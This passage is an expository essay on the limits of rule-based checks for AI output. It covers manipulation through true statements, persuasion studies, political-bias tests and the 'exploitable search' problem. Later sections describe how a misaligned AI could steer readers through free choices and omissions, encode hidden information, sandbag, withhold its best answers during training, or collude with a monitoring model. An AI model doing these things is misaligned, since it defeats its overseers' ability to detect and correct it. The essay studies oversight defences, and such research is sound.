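Targeted tests don't always need that knowledge. Researchers can test whether a model flatters poets without deciding how good a poem is. They can show the model the same poem twice, once with the claim that the user wrote it and once without. If its verdict improves when the user is the author, the model is responding to something other than the poem. A developer could do the same with the blood-thinner trial by asking for summaries on behalf of a hopeful patient and a worried one, then comparing how much information each summary includes about bleeding.

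This is a good way to find faults that vary with the user, but it would miss a model that plays down bleeding for everybody, since the two summaries would match. It also requires judgment about which differences are acceptable. A beginner sharing a first poem may want gentler criticism than a professional, and a model can reasonably adjust its tone without changing its assessment of the poem.

Researchers also disagree about what a sycophancy test should measure. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways studies had defined sycophancy in practice, and pointed out that researchers weren't asking people whether they perceived the answers as sycophantic. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) found evidence of three kinds of sycophancy that rely on different processes inside a model but produce very similar text. If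 that holds more widely, correcting one kind could leave the others in place, and a developer reading the outputs might not see why the problem had only partly gone away.

The experiments with simulated users are more worrying. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training, in some runs as much as three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in the support conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the fix had worked. Model judges recognised the blatant harm when they read conversations like those in the training, so a test can work if it covers the right situations. They were less reliable with the booking assistant's subtler behaviour.

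Someone also has to suspect a fault before anyone can write a targeted test for it. At OpenAI, testers vaguely sensed the fault before the company had measured it, and Greenblatt had to suspect that work was incomplete before he could ask the question that exposed it. People can look for such faults through open-ended reading of a sample of outputs, which is far less work than judging the taste of every output. If a model mistreats 2% of its users in every conversation they have, 149 randomly chosen conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. If it mistreats one user in a thousand, the reader needs about 3,000 conversations for the same chance. The reader must also recognise the mistreatment, and people can miss faults in outputs they read, as the evaluators did in the reading task when they approved two-thirds of the wrong answers.

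## Can a text manipulate its readers when every sentence is true and permitted?

The answers that evaluators wrongly approved in the reading task were false, so anyone with an answer key could have caught them. But a text can also mislead people without containing any errors. A checker that looks only for false claims and broken rules would pass such a text, however much harm it did. The wide view depends heavily on the possibility of such texts.

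### What manipulation is

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential definition of online manipulation: using digital tools to steer someone's decisions without their noticing, by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". One such vulnerability might be a habit of skimming the end of a text. The definition doesn't require falsehood. Lying can influence someone in this way, but so can a true statement in a well-chosen place.

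*Online Manipulation* (2019), a companion paper by the same three philosophers, separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Someone who persuades offers reasons that the other person can weigh, and someone who coerces takes away the acceptable alternatives. Someone who manipulates leaves the alternatives in place but interferes with how the other person weighs the reasons, so Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm is to that person's autonomy rather than any financial loss.

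Other philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden, since people can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. One rival account describes manipulation as careless influence, in which someone influences another person without caring whether they give that person good reasons. This fits language models rather well, because training that rewards any wording people approve of will reward wording that exploits their weaknesses as well as wording that informs them, even if nobody planned this. An accidental slant may not count as manipulation, but it misleads readers just as much.

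The blood-thinner summary could mislead without a false sentence. It could leave out the bleeding figures or mention them briefly at the end, as in the original example. It could also give the benefit as a relative change and the harm as an absolute rate. Suppose four in every hundred untreated patients had a stroke each year and the drug cut this to two. The summary could then say that the drug halves the risk of stroke and causes serious bleeding in two patients in a hundred. Both statements are true, but the benefit sounds like 50% and the harm like 2%, even though the drug causes as many serious bleeds as it prevents strokes. A calm, reassuring tone would make the risk of bleeding seem even smaller.

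### Six true facts about a policy

A small calculation shows how far selection alone can move a careful reader. Suppose six independent facts bear on whether a policy is good. Three of them each double the odds that it is, and the other three each halve the odds. A reader who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and sees all six facts ends with odds of

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1,

so they stay at 50%. A reader who sees only the three favourable facts, and takes them as a fair sample, ends with odds of 8 to 1. That is a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. Every sentence this reader saw would pass a fact check.

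The reader did the sums correctly but trusted the selection. To see how much depends on that trust, suppose that each fact about a good policy has a two-thirds chance of being favourable, and each fact about a bad one has a one-third chance. Facts of this kind double or halve the odds, as in the example. A fair writer who picks three at random will then produce three favourable ones with a probability of 8/27 if the policy is good and 1/27 if it's bad. A slanted writer who can always find three favourable facts will produce the same text either way. If the reader thinks there is a probability q that the writer is slanted, the odds should become

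(q + (1 − q) × 8/27) / (q + (1 − q) × 1/27).

With q at 10%, the reader should end at about 73% instead of 89%, so even slight suspicion should remove about two-fifths of the effect. With q at 50%, the reader should end at about 56%. Anyone who wants to mislead therefore has a strong reason to hide the selection.

Order and emphasis can achieve part of the same result without leaving anything out. Suppose the text includes all six facts but puts the three unfavourable ones last, and the reader gives those three half the weight. Each of them then multiplies the odds by about 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the reader ends at about 74%.

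A rubric with one item for each fact would catch the three missing facts. But the example specifies in advance which facts matter and how much. A real policy may have hundreds of relevant facts, and somebody has to decide which ones belong in a short answer. Informed people can disagree about that, and a developer who writes a list of required facts is still making that judgment.

### Writing assistants that favour one side

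Researchers first tested one-sided AI text on a large scale in writing assistants, which suggest continuations as a person types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad.

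People with a favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue for social media, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants' own opinions seemed to shift too. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The average shifts were small, at 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations.

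Convenience doesn't fully explain the change in what people wrote. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and those who spent four to six minutes on a post still wrote posts noticeably closer to their assistant's view. Few noticed the slant. Only 10% of participants thought the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant agreed with their own view, compared with 30% when it disagreed.

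Jakesch and colleagues didn't report checking whether the suggestions were accurate, but the topic offers few claims to fact-check. One participant wrote that social media helps to create a sense of community, which is true for some people and would pass almost any check. The study is also dated, used a single topic and a deliberately strong slant, and didn't record people's opinions before they wrote.

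A successor study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several researchers from the first study, fixed some of these problems. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports on its two experiments, which involved 2,582 people. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those given AI suggestions favouring the tests moved nearly half a point towards that position on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who didn't accept any suggested words.

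Another group in this experiment read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less. The arguments were the same, so part of the effect must have come from how the product presented them. This is a problem for any overseer who only reads text, because checking the arguments one by one would not reveal that part of the effect.

Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of people who used the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of the unassisted group didn't move. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand didn't make the shift smaller, and neither did telling others about it straight afterwards. Suspicious readers who correct for a slanted selection, like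 the one in the six-fact example, may therefore be rare.

These experiments measured only short-term effects, but small shifts in the same direction can add up. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change the result of an election (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

### Persuasion by sheer volume of facts

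Chatbots can argue for a position more directly, and researchers have checked the accuracy of their arguments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK each talk about politics with one of 19 language models. They instructed each model to persuade the person of a given position on one of 707 issues, using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or giving facts and evidence. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

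Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points relative to a group that had no persuasive conversation. Instructing the model only to be as persuasive as it could moved them by 8.3 points. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more people, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was much more effective than a single 200-word message from it, although by the reported comparison the message still moved people by about seven points.

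*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), compared newer models with skilled people across 18,978 conversations in four experiments. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
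|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

The exact gaps vary by a point or so with the statistical model, but the AI systems beat every group of people. They also raised more money when people could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI system gave an average of 21 pence more, and those who talked to the canvassers gave 7 pence more.

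The second-to-last row of the table suggests that the AI systems' advantage came from the length and speed of their messages. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers slowed the AI systems down and shortened their messages, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

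This result suggests that developers could limit the length and speed of messages on political topics, a simple rule they could enforce without judging the content. A program can count words, so the rule fits easily within the narrow view. But it would also make honest answers shorter and slower, and the limited AI systems still persuaded people as well as the coached debaters did.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The shift caused by AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the shift caused by people. The effect on a new donation had also disappeared. A single conversation may therefore matter little in the long run, but the study didn't test the effect of weekly conversations with the same system.

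### How much of this would a fact check remove?

The persuasive models did make false claims. In the 2025 experiments, a model with web search, whose ratings were tested against those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. Settings that made models more persuasive generally also made them less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

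The false claims don't seem to have contributed much to the persuasion, although these figures seem to support the narrow view because a checker could catch such claims. When researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it didn't become more persuasive and, if anything, was slightly less so. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. This suggests that false claims were mainly a by-product of making so many claims.

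Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. Their estimates allow a rough calculation of how much persuasion would remain after a perfect fact check.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Inaccurate claims | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Accurate claims | 4.7 | 15.5 |

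Even without its inaccurate claims, the most persuasive system would make nearly three times as many claims as the average one. If each claim adds 0.3 points to the shift, deleting the 6.6 inaccurate ones would reduce it by about two points, to around 14. This estimate is rough, because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing different strategies and the claims may not all count equally. A claim also counted as accurate if it scored above just 50 out of 100, so a stricter check would remove more of them.

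The 2026 study is consistent with this. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. There was almost no correlation (0.05) between how much of what a partner said was inaccurate and whether people felt the partner had lied or made things up. Readers evidently can't check facts for themselves, which is a good reason to have a fact check. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so developers can reduce false claims without giving up capable models.

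These experiments measured persuasion, not whether people ended up with worse opinions. Someone who hears 15 accurate and relevant facts may have good reason to change their mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes similar experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, where models persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence, which sounds like ordinary campaigning. But the researchers' instructions, not the weight of the evidence, determined which side the models took. People heard something like the three favourable facts, with many more facts on the chosen side.

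### Making slant checkable across many answers

Defenders of the narrow view could reply that developers can check for slant by defining its signs and counting them across many answers, as researchers did with overly broad conclusions in medical summaries. The two leading American AI companies published tests of this kind for political bias in late 2025.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an equally charged conservative one. Another model grades every answer for five kinds of bias, including dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, and stating political opinions as the tested model's own. One of the five, "asymmetric coverage", concerns selection and emphasis. OpenAI recognised that bias can occur "even when individual facts are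 correct", so the test covers bias that a fact check would miss.

Scores ran from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. Among the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount, especially those with a liberal slant. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias.

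That last figure is less reassuring than it looks because, as OpenAI says, few people ask politically slanted questions. If one answer in a hundred dealt with politics, an overall rate of 0.01% could still mean that one political answer in a hundred was biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests, such as one to argue for a Democratic health policy and another to argue for a Republican one. A grader compares the model's two answers and asks whether they are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. Three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. This method can reveal a slant that neither answer shows by itself.

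Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Its own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94% for even-handedness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison wasn't entirely equal. For example, the Claude models had standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions. Companies have since released newer models, so the scores are more useful for understanding the method than for judging today's products.

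The main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. This makes the test repeatable, but two graders can agree because they overlook the same thing. The two models also made different mistakes. According to the appendix to Anthropic's report, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the request asked.

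Human readers may judge the same answers differently. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, described a study in which both Republicans and Democrats thought popular models leaned left on contentious topics. Their impressions could be wrong, and the study came before both companies' tests. But a developer who wants to know whether readers trust a model's balance has to ask them.

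These tests weaken the claim that emphasis can't be checked, because they let developers measure part of it, compare it between models and reduce it through training. But Anthropic warned that political bias has no agreed definition, and that other reasonable measures might give quite different results.

### What tests of balance miss

Both tests require someone to identify the sides in advance, because nobody can write the second half of a pair without knowing the possible slant. American politics has two well-known sides, but most subjects, including the blood thinner, don't. The model might write equally good essays for and against the drug and still bury the bleeding risk in every ordinary summary. The same applies to an AI system's report on whether a company's safety monitoring is good enough.

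A balanced text can also mislead. Suppose five of the six facts about the policy were favourable and one was unfavourable. All six together would give odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. A text that presented one fact from each side would look fair but leave the reader at 50%. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by asking for several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. But someone still has to decide whether there is a consensus, and the two sides often disagree about that.

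Comparing two equally good essays on a health policy also won't reveal an omission they share, such as a third option that both ignore. Because developers use such tests to guide training, a model may improve on the kinds of bias the tests measure while other kinds stay the same or get worse, as happened with incomplete rubrics.

Influence fitted to one person is harder to catch. Anthropic's test used a single short request and a single answer, so it couldn't reveal a slant that builds up over a conversation or depends on what the model knows about the user. Products now routinely adapt answers to the user. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings that let users choose a more cautious, direct or encouraging tone, and says these change how the model communicates facts, not the facts themselves. Such settings are useful to a teacher who wants clear explanations, but a true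 text can also mislead through emphasis and tone.

The evidence on how much tailoring adds to persuasion is mixed. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving models information about each person increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* contrasts this with a 2024 study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. The models in the 2025 experiments had one conversation with each person and knew only their initial opinion, their reasons for it and a few facts such as age and party. A system that has talked to someone for a year would have much more information about them, which it could use to help or harm them.

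Developers could extend the paired tests by giving a model the same request with different user histories, as they can when testing for flattery. They could also measure how a text changes readers' views. In one experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 readers gave their views on a 0–100 scale before and after reading paragraphs written by people or with AI, with off-topic paragraphs on subjects like lighthouses for comparison. A method like this works without a definition of slant in the text, but someone still has to know which change in the readers' views would be justified.

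### A law against manipulative techniques

The narrow view holds that an overseer can check whether a rule was broken. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is a difficult case for this view because the rule itself forbids manipulation. The article bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

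The article lists "manipulative" and "deceptive" as alternatives, so a text containing only true statements could apparently break the rule. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, and this ban resembles the definition by Susser and colleagues.

Suppose a regulator suspected that the blood-thinner summary broke the first ban. A randomised comparison could show whether more patients chose the drug after reading it than after reading a neutral version. This would be useful evidence because the article covers effects on groups as well as on individuals. But the regulator would have to decide what a neutral version looks like, how much impairment is "appreciable", and whether the technique was purposeful if the slant had emerged from training without anyone wanting it. The act's preamble says that a company needn't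 have intended the harm, which helps with only part of the last question.

The preamble also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, aren't manipulative in themselves. Advertisers routinely choose the favourable facts and leave out the rest. Deciding when this becomes manipulation takes the kind of judgment that the narrow view was meant to avoid, and the rule requires it even if the overseer has no strong opinions about style.

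A developer could replace that judgment with a list of signs, such as fake deadlines, hidden sponsorship and one-sided coverage, and check every answer for them. This would catch the obvious cases with little effort. But the law doesn't limit manipulation to the signs on a developer's list, and the developer could still face a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a case the list didn't cover.

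## Can a system do harm by choosing among equally good answers?

In the experiments on writing assistants and chatbots, researchers told the models which side to favour. A system with a goal of its own could favour a side without being told to, by using the choices that its task leaves open. Hilton, Pfau and Irving (2025) call this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search*, and they call the open choices free parameters. A choice is free if several options score equally well on the developers' stated criteria.

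In one example, developers ask an AI system which experiments to run first. Its recommendations are sound, but it systematically fails to mention problems that the researchers have overlooked. A reviewer who checks the advice line by line finds nothing to correct. Any single omission is easy to excuse because short advice has to leave something out, but together the omissions could steer a whole research programme.

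Writing code leaves similar freedom, because many different programs pass the same tests and some of them are easier to attack later. *How to safely use an optimizer* states the worry more generally by imagining a powerful but untrustworthy system that returns a high-scoring answer to any problem. Nobody could be sure that the system didn't also pick the answer for another purpose.

The low-stakes argument doesn't remove this worry. Retraining corrects the answers that the reward marks down, and these answers earn a high reward.

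### How much room a reward leaves

Hilton and colleagues describe the problem with two rewards. The visible reward R(x, y) scores an answer y to a request x between 0 and 1. Nobody can usually find the best possible answer, so they compare the system with A\*, an agent whose average reward is close to the best that is practical. A system A looks acceptable if

average of R(x, A(x)) ≥ average of R(x, A\*(x)) − ε,

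where ε is a small tolerance. The hidden reward S measures how well an answer serves the system's own goal. A misaligned system tries to make S as high as it can while staying within the tolerance.

Even if answers count as equally good only when their scores are identical, a system can have many to choose from. Suppose that writing a page of advice involves 20 independent choices, each between two options that always score the same, such as which of two equally relevant experiments to mention first. Then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, versions of the page have the same reward.

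Suppose also that each choice moves the reader half a percentage point towards or away from some conclusion, and that the effects add up. A system that chooses at random will typically move a reader about two points one way or the other. Its average effect over 1,000 pages will be less than a tenth of a point. A system that always chooses the option that serves its goal will move every reader ten points in the same direction. Random choice would produce that version of the page about one time in a million.

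An overseer who knew which options served the goal could expose the system by counting how often it chose them. A thousand pages contain 20,000 choices. A system choosing at random between two options each time would pick the one that served the goal between about 49.3% and 50.7% of the time in 19 cases out of 20, so even a rate of 55% would stand out. But the overseer has to know what to count, and the tests for political balance had the same weakness.

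The tolerance adds more room. If A\* averages 0.90 and ε is 0.01, a system could match A\* on 98% of requests and score 0.5 lower on the other 2%. Developers can deal with this more easily than with ties, because they can look at the worst scores as well as the average, whereas no score distinguishes between tied answers.

Hilton and colleagues give a second version of the problem that doesn't mention a hidden goal. Twenty free choices between two options can carry 20 bits of information, so a system could use them to record something unrelated to the request. If developers could keep the choices from carrying such information, it would also be hard for a system to use them for a hidden goal. This version is convenient for theory because researchers don't have to guess the goal.

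### Why adding randomness is difficult

The obvious remedy is to make the system choose at random among the good answers. A standard method in computer science is to pick a random rule, called a hash function, that turns every answer into a string of k zeros and ones, and to accept only answers whose string is all zeros. About one answer in 2ᵏ qualifies. With 20 free choices and k set to 20, about one version of the page would remain, and the random rule would determine which one.

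To find it, the system would have to try about a million versions on average. Hilton and colleagues expect k to run into the thousands for realistic tasks such as writing long programs, and even at k = 1,000 the search could never finish.

Developers can also reward the system for variety by adding a bonus during training for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. In the ideal case, the system gives each answer with a probability proportional to its reward, so a hidden goal cannot influence its choice. But Hilton and colleagues think training will usually fall short of this ideal, and the bonus may then reward the wrong variety. If 15 of the 20 choices concern wording and five concern substance, a system that varies only the wording has three-quarters of the possible entropy. Similarly, a system that writes code could vary the names of variables without making the code any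 safer.

### A game that punishes predictable choices

Hilton and colleagues therefore propose a four-step game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob, based on an idea that David "Davidad" Dalrymple suggested to them. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

1. Bob reads the request and picks a classifier, a rule that labels some answers "evil". He doesn't show it to Alice.
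2. Alice writes an answer.
3. If the classifier doesn't label her answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer with a similar score that the classifier doesn't label evil.

Bob can label even harmless answers "evil", and the outcome depends on whether he can predict Alice's choice. Suppose a request has four equally good answers. If Alice always gives the first, Bob can pick a classifier that accepts only the second and win every time. If she gives the four answers with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, he can accept only the last, and she will win 10% of the time. Her best strategy is to give each answer a quarter of the time, which guarantees her a 25% chance of winning whichever answer Bob accepts. Bob does best by choosing the accepted answer at random.

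In one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, Alice spreads her answers evenly over everything that earns a high reward. She therefore can't favour the answers that serve a hidden goal, and the developers never have to know what that goal is. Hilton and colleagues argue that this is the only equilibrium when computing power is unlimited.

Spreading answers evenly helps only if enough of them are harmless. Hilton and colleagues deliberately set a weak target, that no more than half of Alice's answers should be bad. To reach it, they assume that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar visible reward. This would hold if bad answers were good answers with subtle flaws that someone could remove without lowering the score much.

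The guarantee of one half also seems to require that different bad answers have different good neighbours. Suppose an answer could contain any combination of three removable flaws, giving eight versions, only one of which has no flaws. If all eight score the same and the system picks each with equal probability, it would give a flawed answer seven times out of eight, although each particular flaw would appear only half the time.

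Halving how often a particular flaw appears may still help a lot when the harm depends on repetition. If a hidden plan required the same flaw in 20 separate answers, and each answer independently had a one-half chance of containing it, the plan would succeed about once in a million attempts. But a rate of one half is useless when a single bad answer is catastrophic. Hilton and colleagues designed the remedy for low-stakes settings. They expect that any method that can rule out every vulnerability in a high-stakes setting would also solve this problem.

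With unlimited computing power, the game leads to the same result as the ideal version of the entropy bonus. It may work better in practice because developers can limit Bob to a small set of classifiers. Each classifier could be a short written prompt, such as a demand that the answer draw on a particular paper. An answer would count as evil if a language model assigned it a lower probability with the prompt than without it. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Bob would ignore that sort of variety and Alice would gain nothing from it. This method works only if short prompts can pick out every kind of harmful answer. The game also adds the risk that Alice and Bob share a bad goal and collude, with Bob failing to look for the alternatives that would expose Alice.

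### Is the omission really invisible?

In the discussion of *Unexploitable search*, a commenter objected to the example of research advice, arguing that a system which keeps quiet about an overlooked problem is underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. If judges could recognise the problem once they read about it, they would prefer advice that mentioned it. The two answers wouldn't be equally good, and ordinary training would favour the better one. On this account, the real danger is an answer that does well on everything anyone can check and also pursues a side goal too subtly for people to recognise, even with the best possible explanation.

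A co-author replied that two cases go beyond ordinary sandbagging. In one, a system can easily find a harmful answer, but nobody can easily find an argument that would show people what is wrong with it. In the other, people could recognise any single catastrophic step but not a plan spread over many steps, perhaps because no reviewer sees all of them. The commenter didn't dispute that such cases exist, but denied that the advice example was one.

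The objection to the example seems right, but a comparison exposes an omission only if somebody supplies the fuller answer. If the same system writes both answers and leaves the problem out of both, the judges won't find out about it. UK AISI's research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* discusses this as exploration hacking, in which a system withholds its best answers during training so that training can't change its behaviour. It points out that this also creates freedom a system could use to do harm. A critique model or a human expert who noticed the missing point would make the comparison informative again. This partly supports the narrow view, because some apparent matters of emphasis would become checkable once a good enough alternative was available.

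### Would the game make a harmless system worse?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who described how models oversell their work, made a more damaging objection. If the developers succeed in focusing Bob's classifiers on real harm, a system that always gives harmless answers becomes predictable. Bob can reverse the classifier so it accepts only harmful answers, and the harmless system loses every time. To avoid this, Alice has to give harmful answers about half the time, even if she would otherwise never give one.

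A small example shows how much depends on the classifiers. Suppose that 100 answers score equally well and one of them is harmful.

| Classifiers Bob can use | Harmful answers at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Any that accepts a single answer | 1% |
| Only "accept harmless answers" and "accept harmful answers" | 50% |

In the first case, Alice has to spread her choices over 100 answers, nearly all of them harmless. In the second, only two options matter, and she has to choose each equally often. Greenblatt saw no way to turn a rule that encourages harm half the time into one that almost never encourages it, and he considered the proposal "sunk".

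The author first replied that harmless answers normally far outnumber harmful ones, so a system that always gives harmless answers is close to the ideal even spread. Greenblatt answered that this argument relies on the ideal case, which the small set of classifiers was supposed to make unnecessary. The author then argued that classifiers about safety would be only a small part of Bob's set. Against a harmless Alice, Bob would mostly use classifiers about other things, such as the structure of an answer. Against an Alice who kept pursuing one hidden goal, he would use those she couldn't satisfy while pursuing it.

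The author also separated three targets for the game, from easiest to hardest: making sure the system's answers cover nearly all reasonable options, stopping it from serving the same hidden goal across many answers, and making harmful answers of every kind rare. The author thought the first two might be achievable but the third needed a very strong assumption, which probably doesn't hold for deliberate weaknesses in code. The author thereby concedes much of Greenblatt's objection. Without the third target, the method would only make harm less coordinated, and a developer with an already harmless system would have reason not to use it.

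### Staying close to human choices

Greenblatt preferred to penalise a system for departing from what a person would have done. At points partway through the system's work, a person takes over and continues it as well and as safely as they can. The developers train another model to imitate these continuations, and then use it as the reference. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over the system's answers of

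log₂(probability the system gives the answer / probability the reference gives it).

In the example with 20 free choices, suppose people pick each option half the time. A system that chooses as people do receives no penalty, while one that always produces the single version serving its goal receives a penalty of 20 bits. The penalty therefore measures how much of the available freedom the system has used. The penalty also depends on how unusual each choice is. It is one bit for always taking an option that people take half the time, and about ten bits for always taking one that people take once in a thousand times.

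Unlike the game, this penalty discourages behaviour that would be strange for a person, which is probably often a sign of exploitation. It does not protect against faults that people share. More than half of the medical abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee examined drew a broad conclusion, so a system that imitated those abstracts could do the same with almost no penalty.

The reference model also has to be trustworthy. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, warns that a model trained only to continue human writing might behave differently on text that an AI system began. People therefore have to continue the system's unfinished work. The essay's guess is that this would cost less than ten times as much as collecting complete human answers, although the cost could rise when the text is obviously not human.

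One author initially thought Greenblatt meant a penalty relative to an ordinary base model, but withdrew that criticism after reading the essay. The author's remaining worry was that the method would limit a system to roughly human ability and require a continuing supply of skilled people, neither of which suits advanced AI research. The author could imagine preferring the method if access to such people were cheap.

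Penalising a system for straying from human choices could plausibly limit its ability, but the penalty is less restrictive than pure imitation. In *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, researchers let chess and Go programs search for good moves while penalising them for straying from human play. These programs played better than ones that only imitated people, and also predicted human moves more accurately. However, chess and Go have a definite winner, so the programs had a reliable signal of when departing from human play was worthwhile.

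Other work casts doubt on whether closeness guarantees safety. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a model of a trusted person can differ from the person. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out that the person would do something odd, so it gives odd actions some probability, which a system seeking reward can exploit. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the type of error in the reward also matters. A weaker penalty can still lead to good results if very large errors are rare enough. But when they are more common (heavy-tailed), a system can earn an enormous reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the model it started from.

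### What researchers have tested

The case for the game rests mainly on theory. In the discussion, one author said that convincing evidence would come from training a model to write code with vulnerabilities, then training it further on the game and seeing whether the rate of vulnerabilities returned to normal in a reasonable time. In August 2025, UK AISI still listed this kind of work among new questions on which it knew of no earlier research. It asked for a simple benchmark that reveals the problem, a contest between teams attacking and defending a remedy, and tests of entropy bonuses, KL penalties and games that reward diversity.

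*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested whether language models can choose unpredictably, using games such as rock paper scissors against an opponent that knew how likely the model was to make each move. Models with alignment training, which teaches them to behave as developers want, were generally easier to beat than base models without it. Ordinary training can therefore produce predictable choices, so they are not a sign of a hidden goal.

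*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) studied a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they differ. Greenblatt's two-classifier case has the same structure. The experiment measured how much an opponent could gain by learning each model's habits, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium earnings.

| Model | Opponent's gain without a randomiser | With a randomiser |
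|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |

All six models were exploitable on their own, and much less so when they had a source of random choices. The analysis was exploratory, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna the remaining gain could be zero. A randomiser should help in the same way when a system chooses from a short list. Open-ended advice is harder because the system has to draw up the list itself, and a randomiser can't pick an experiment that the system left off.

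### A third way to handle taste

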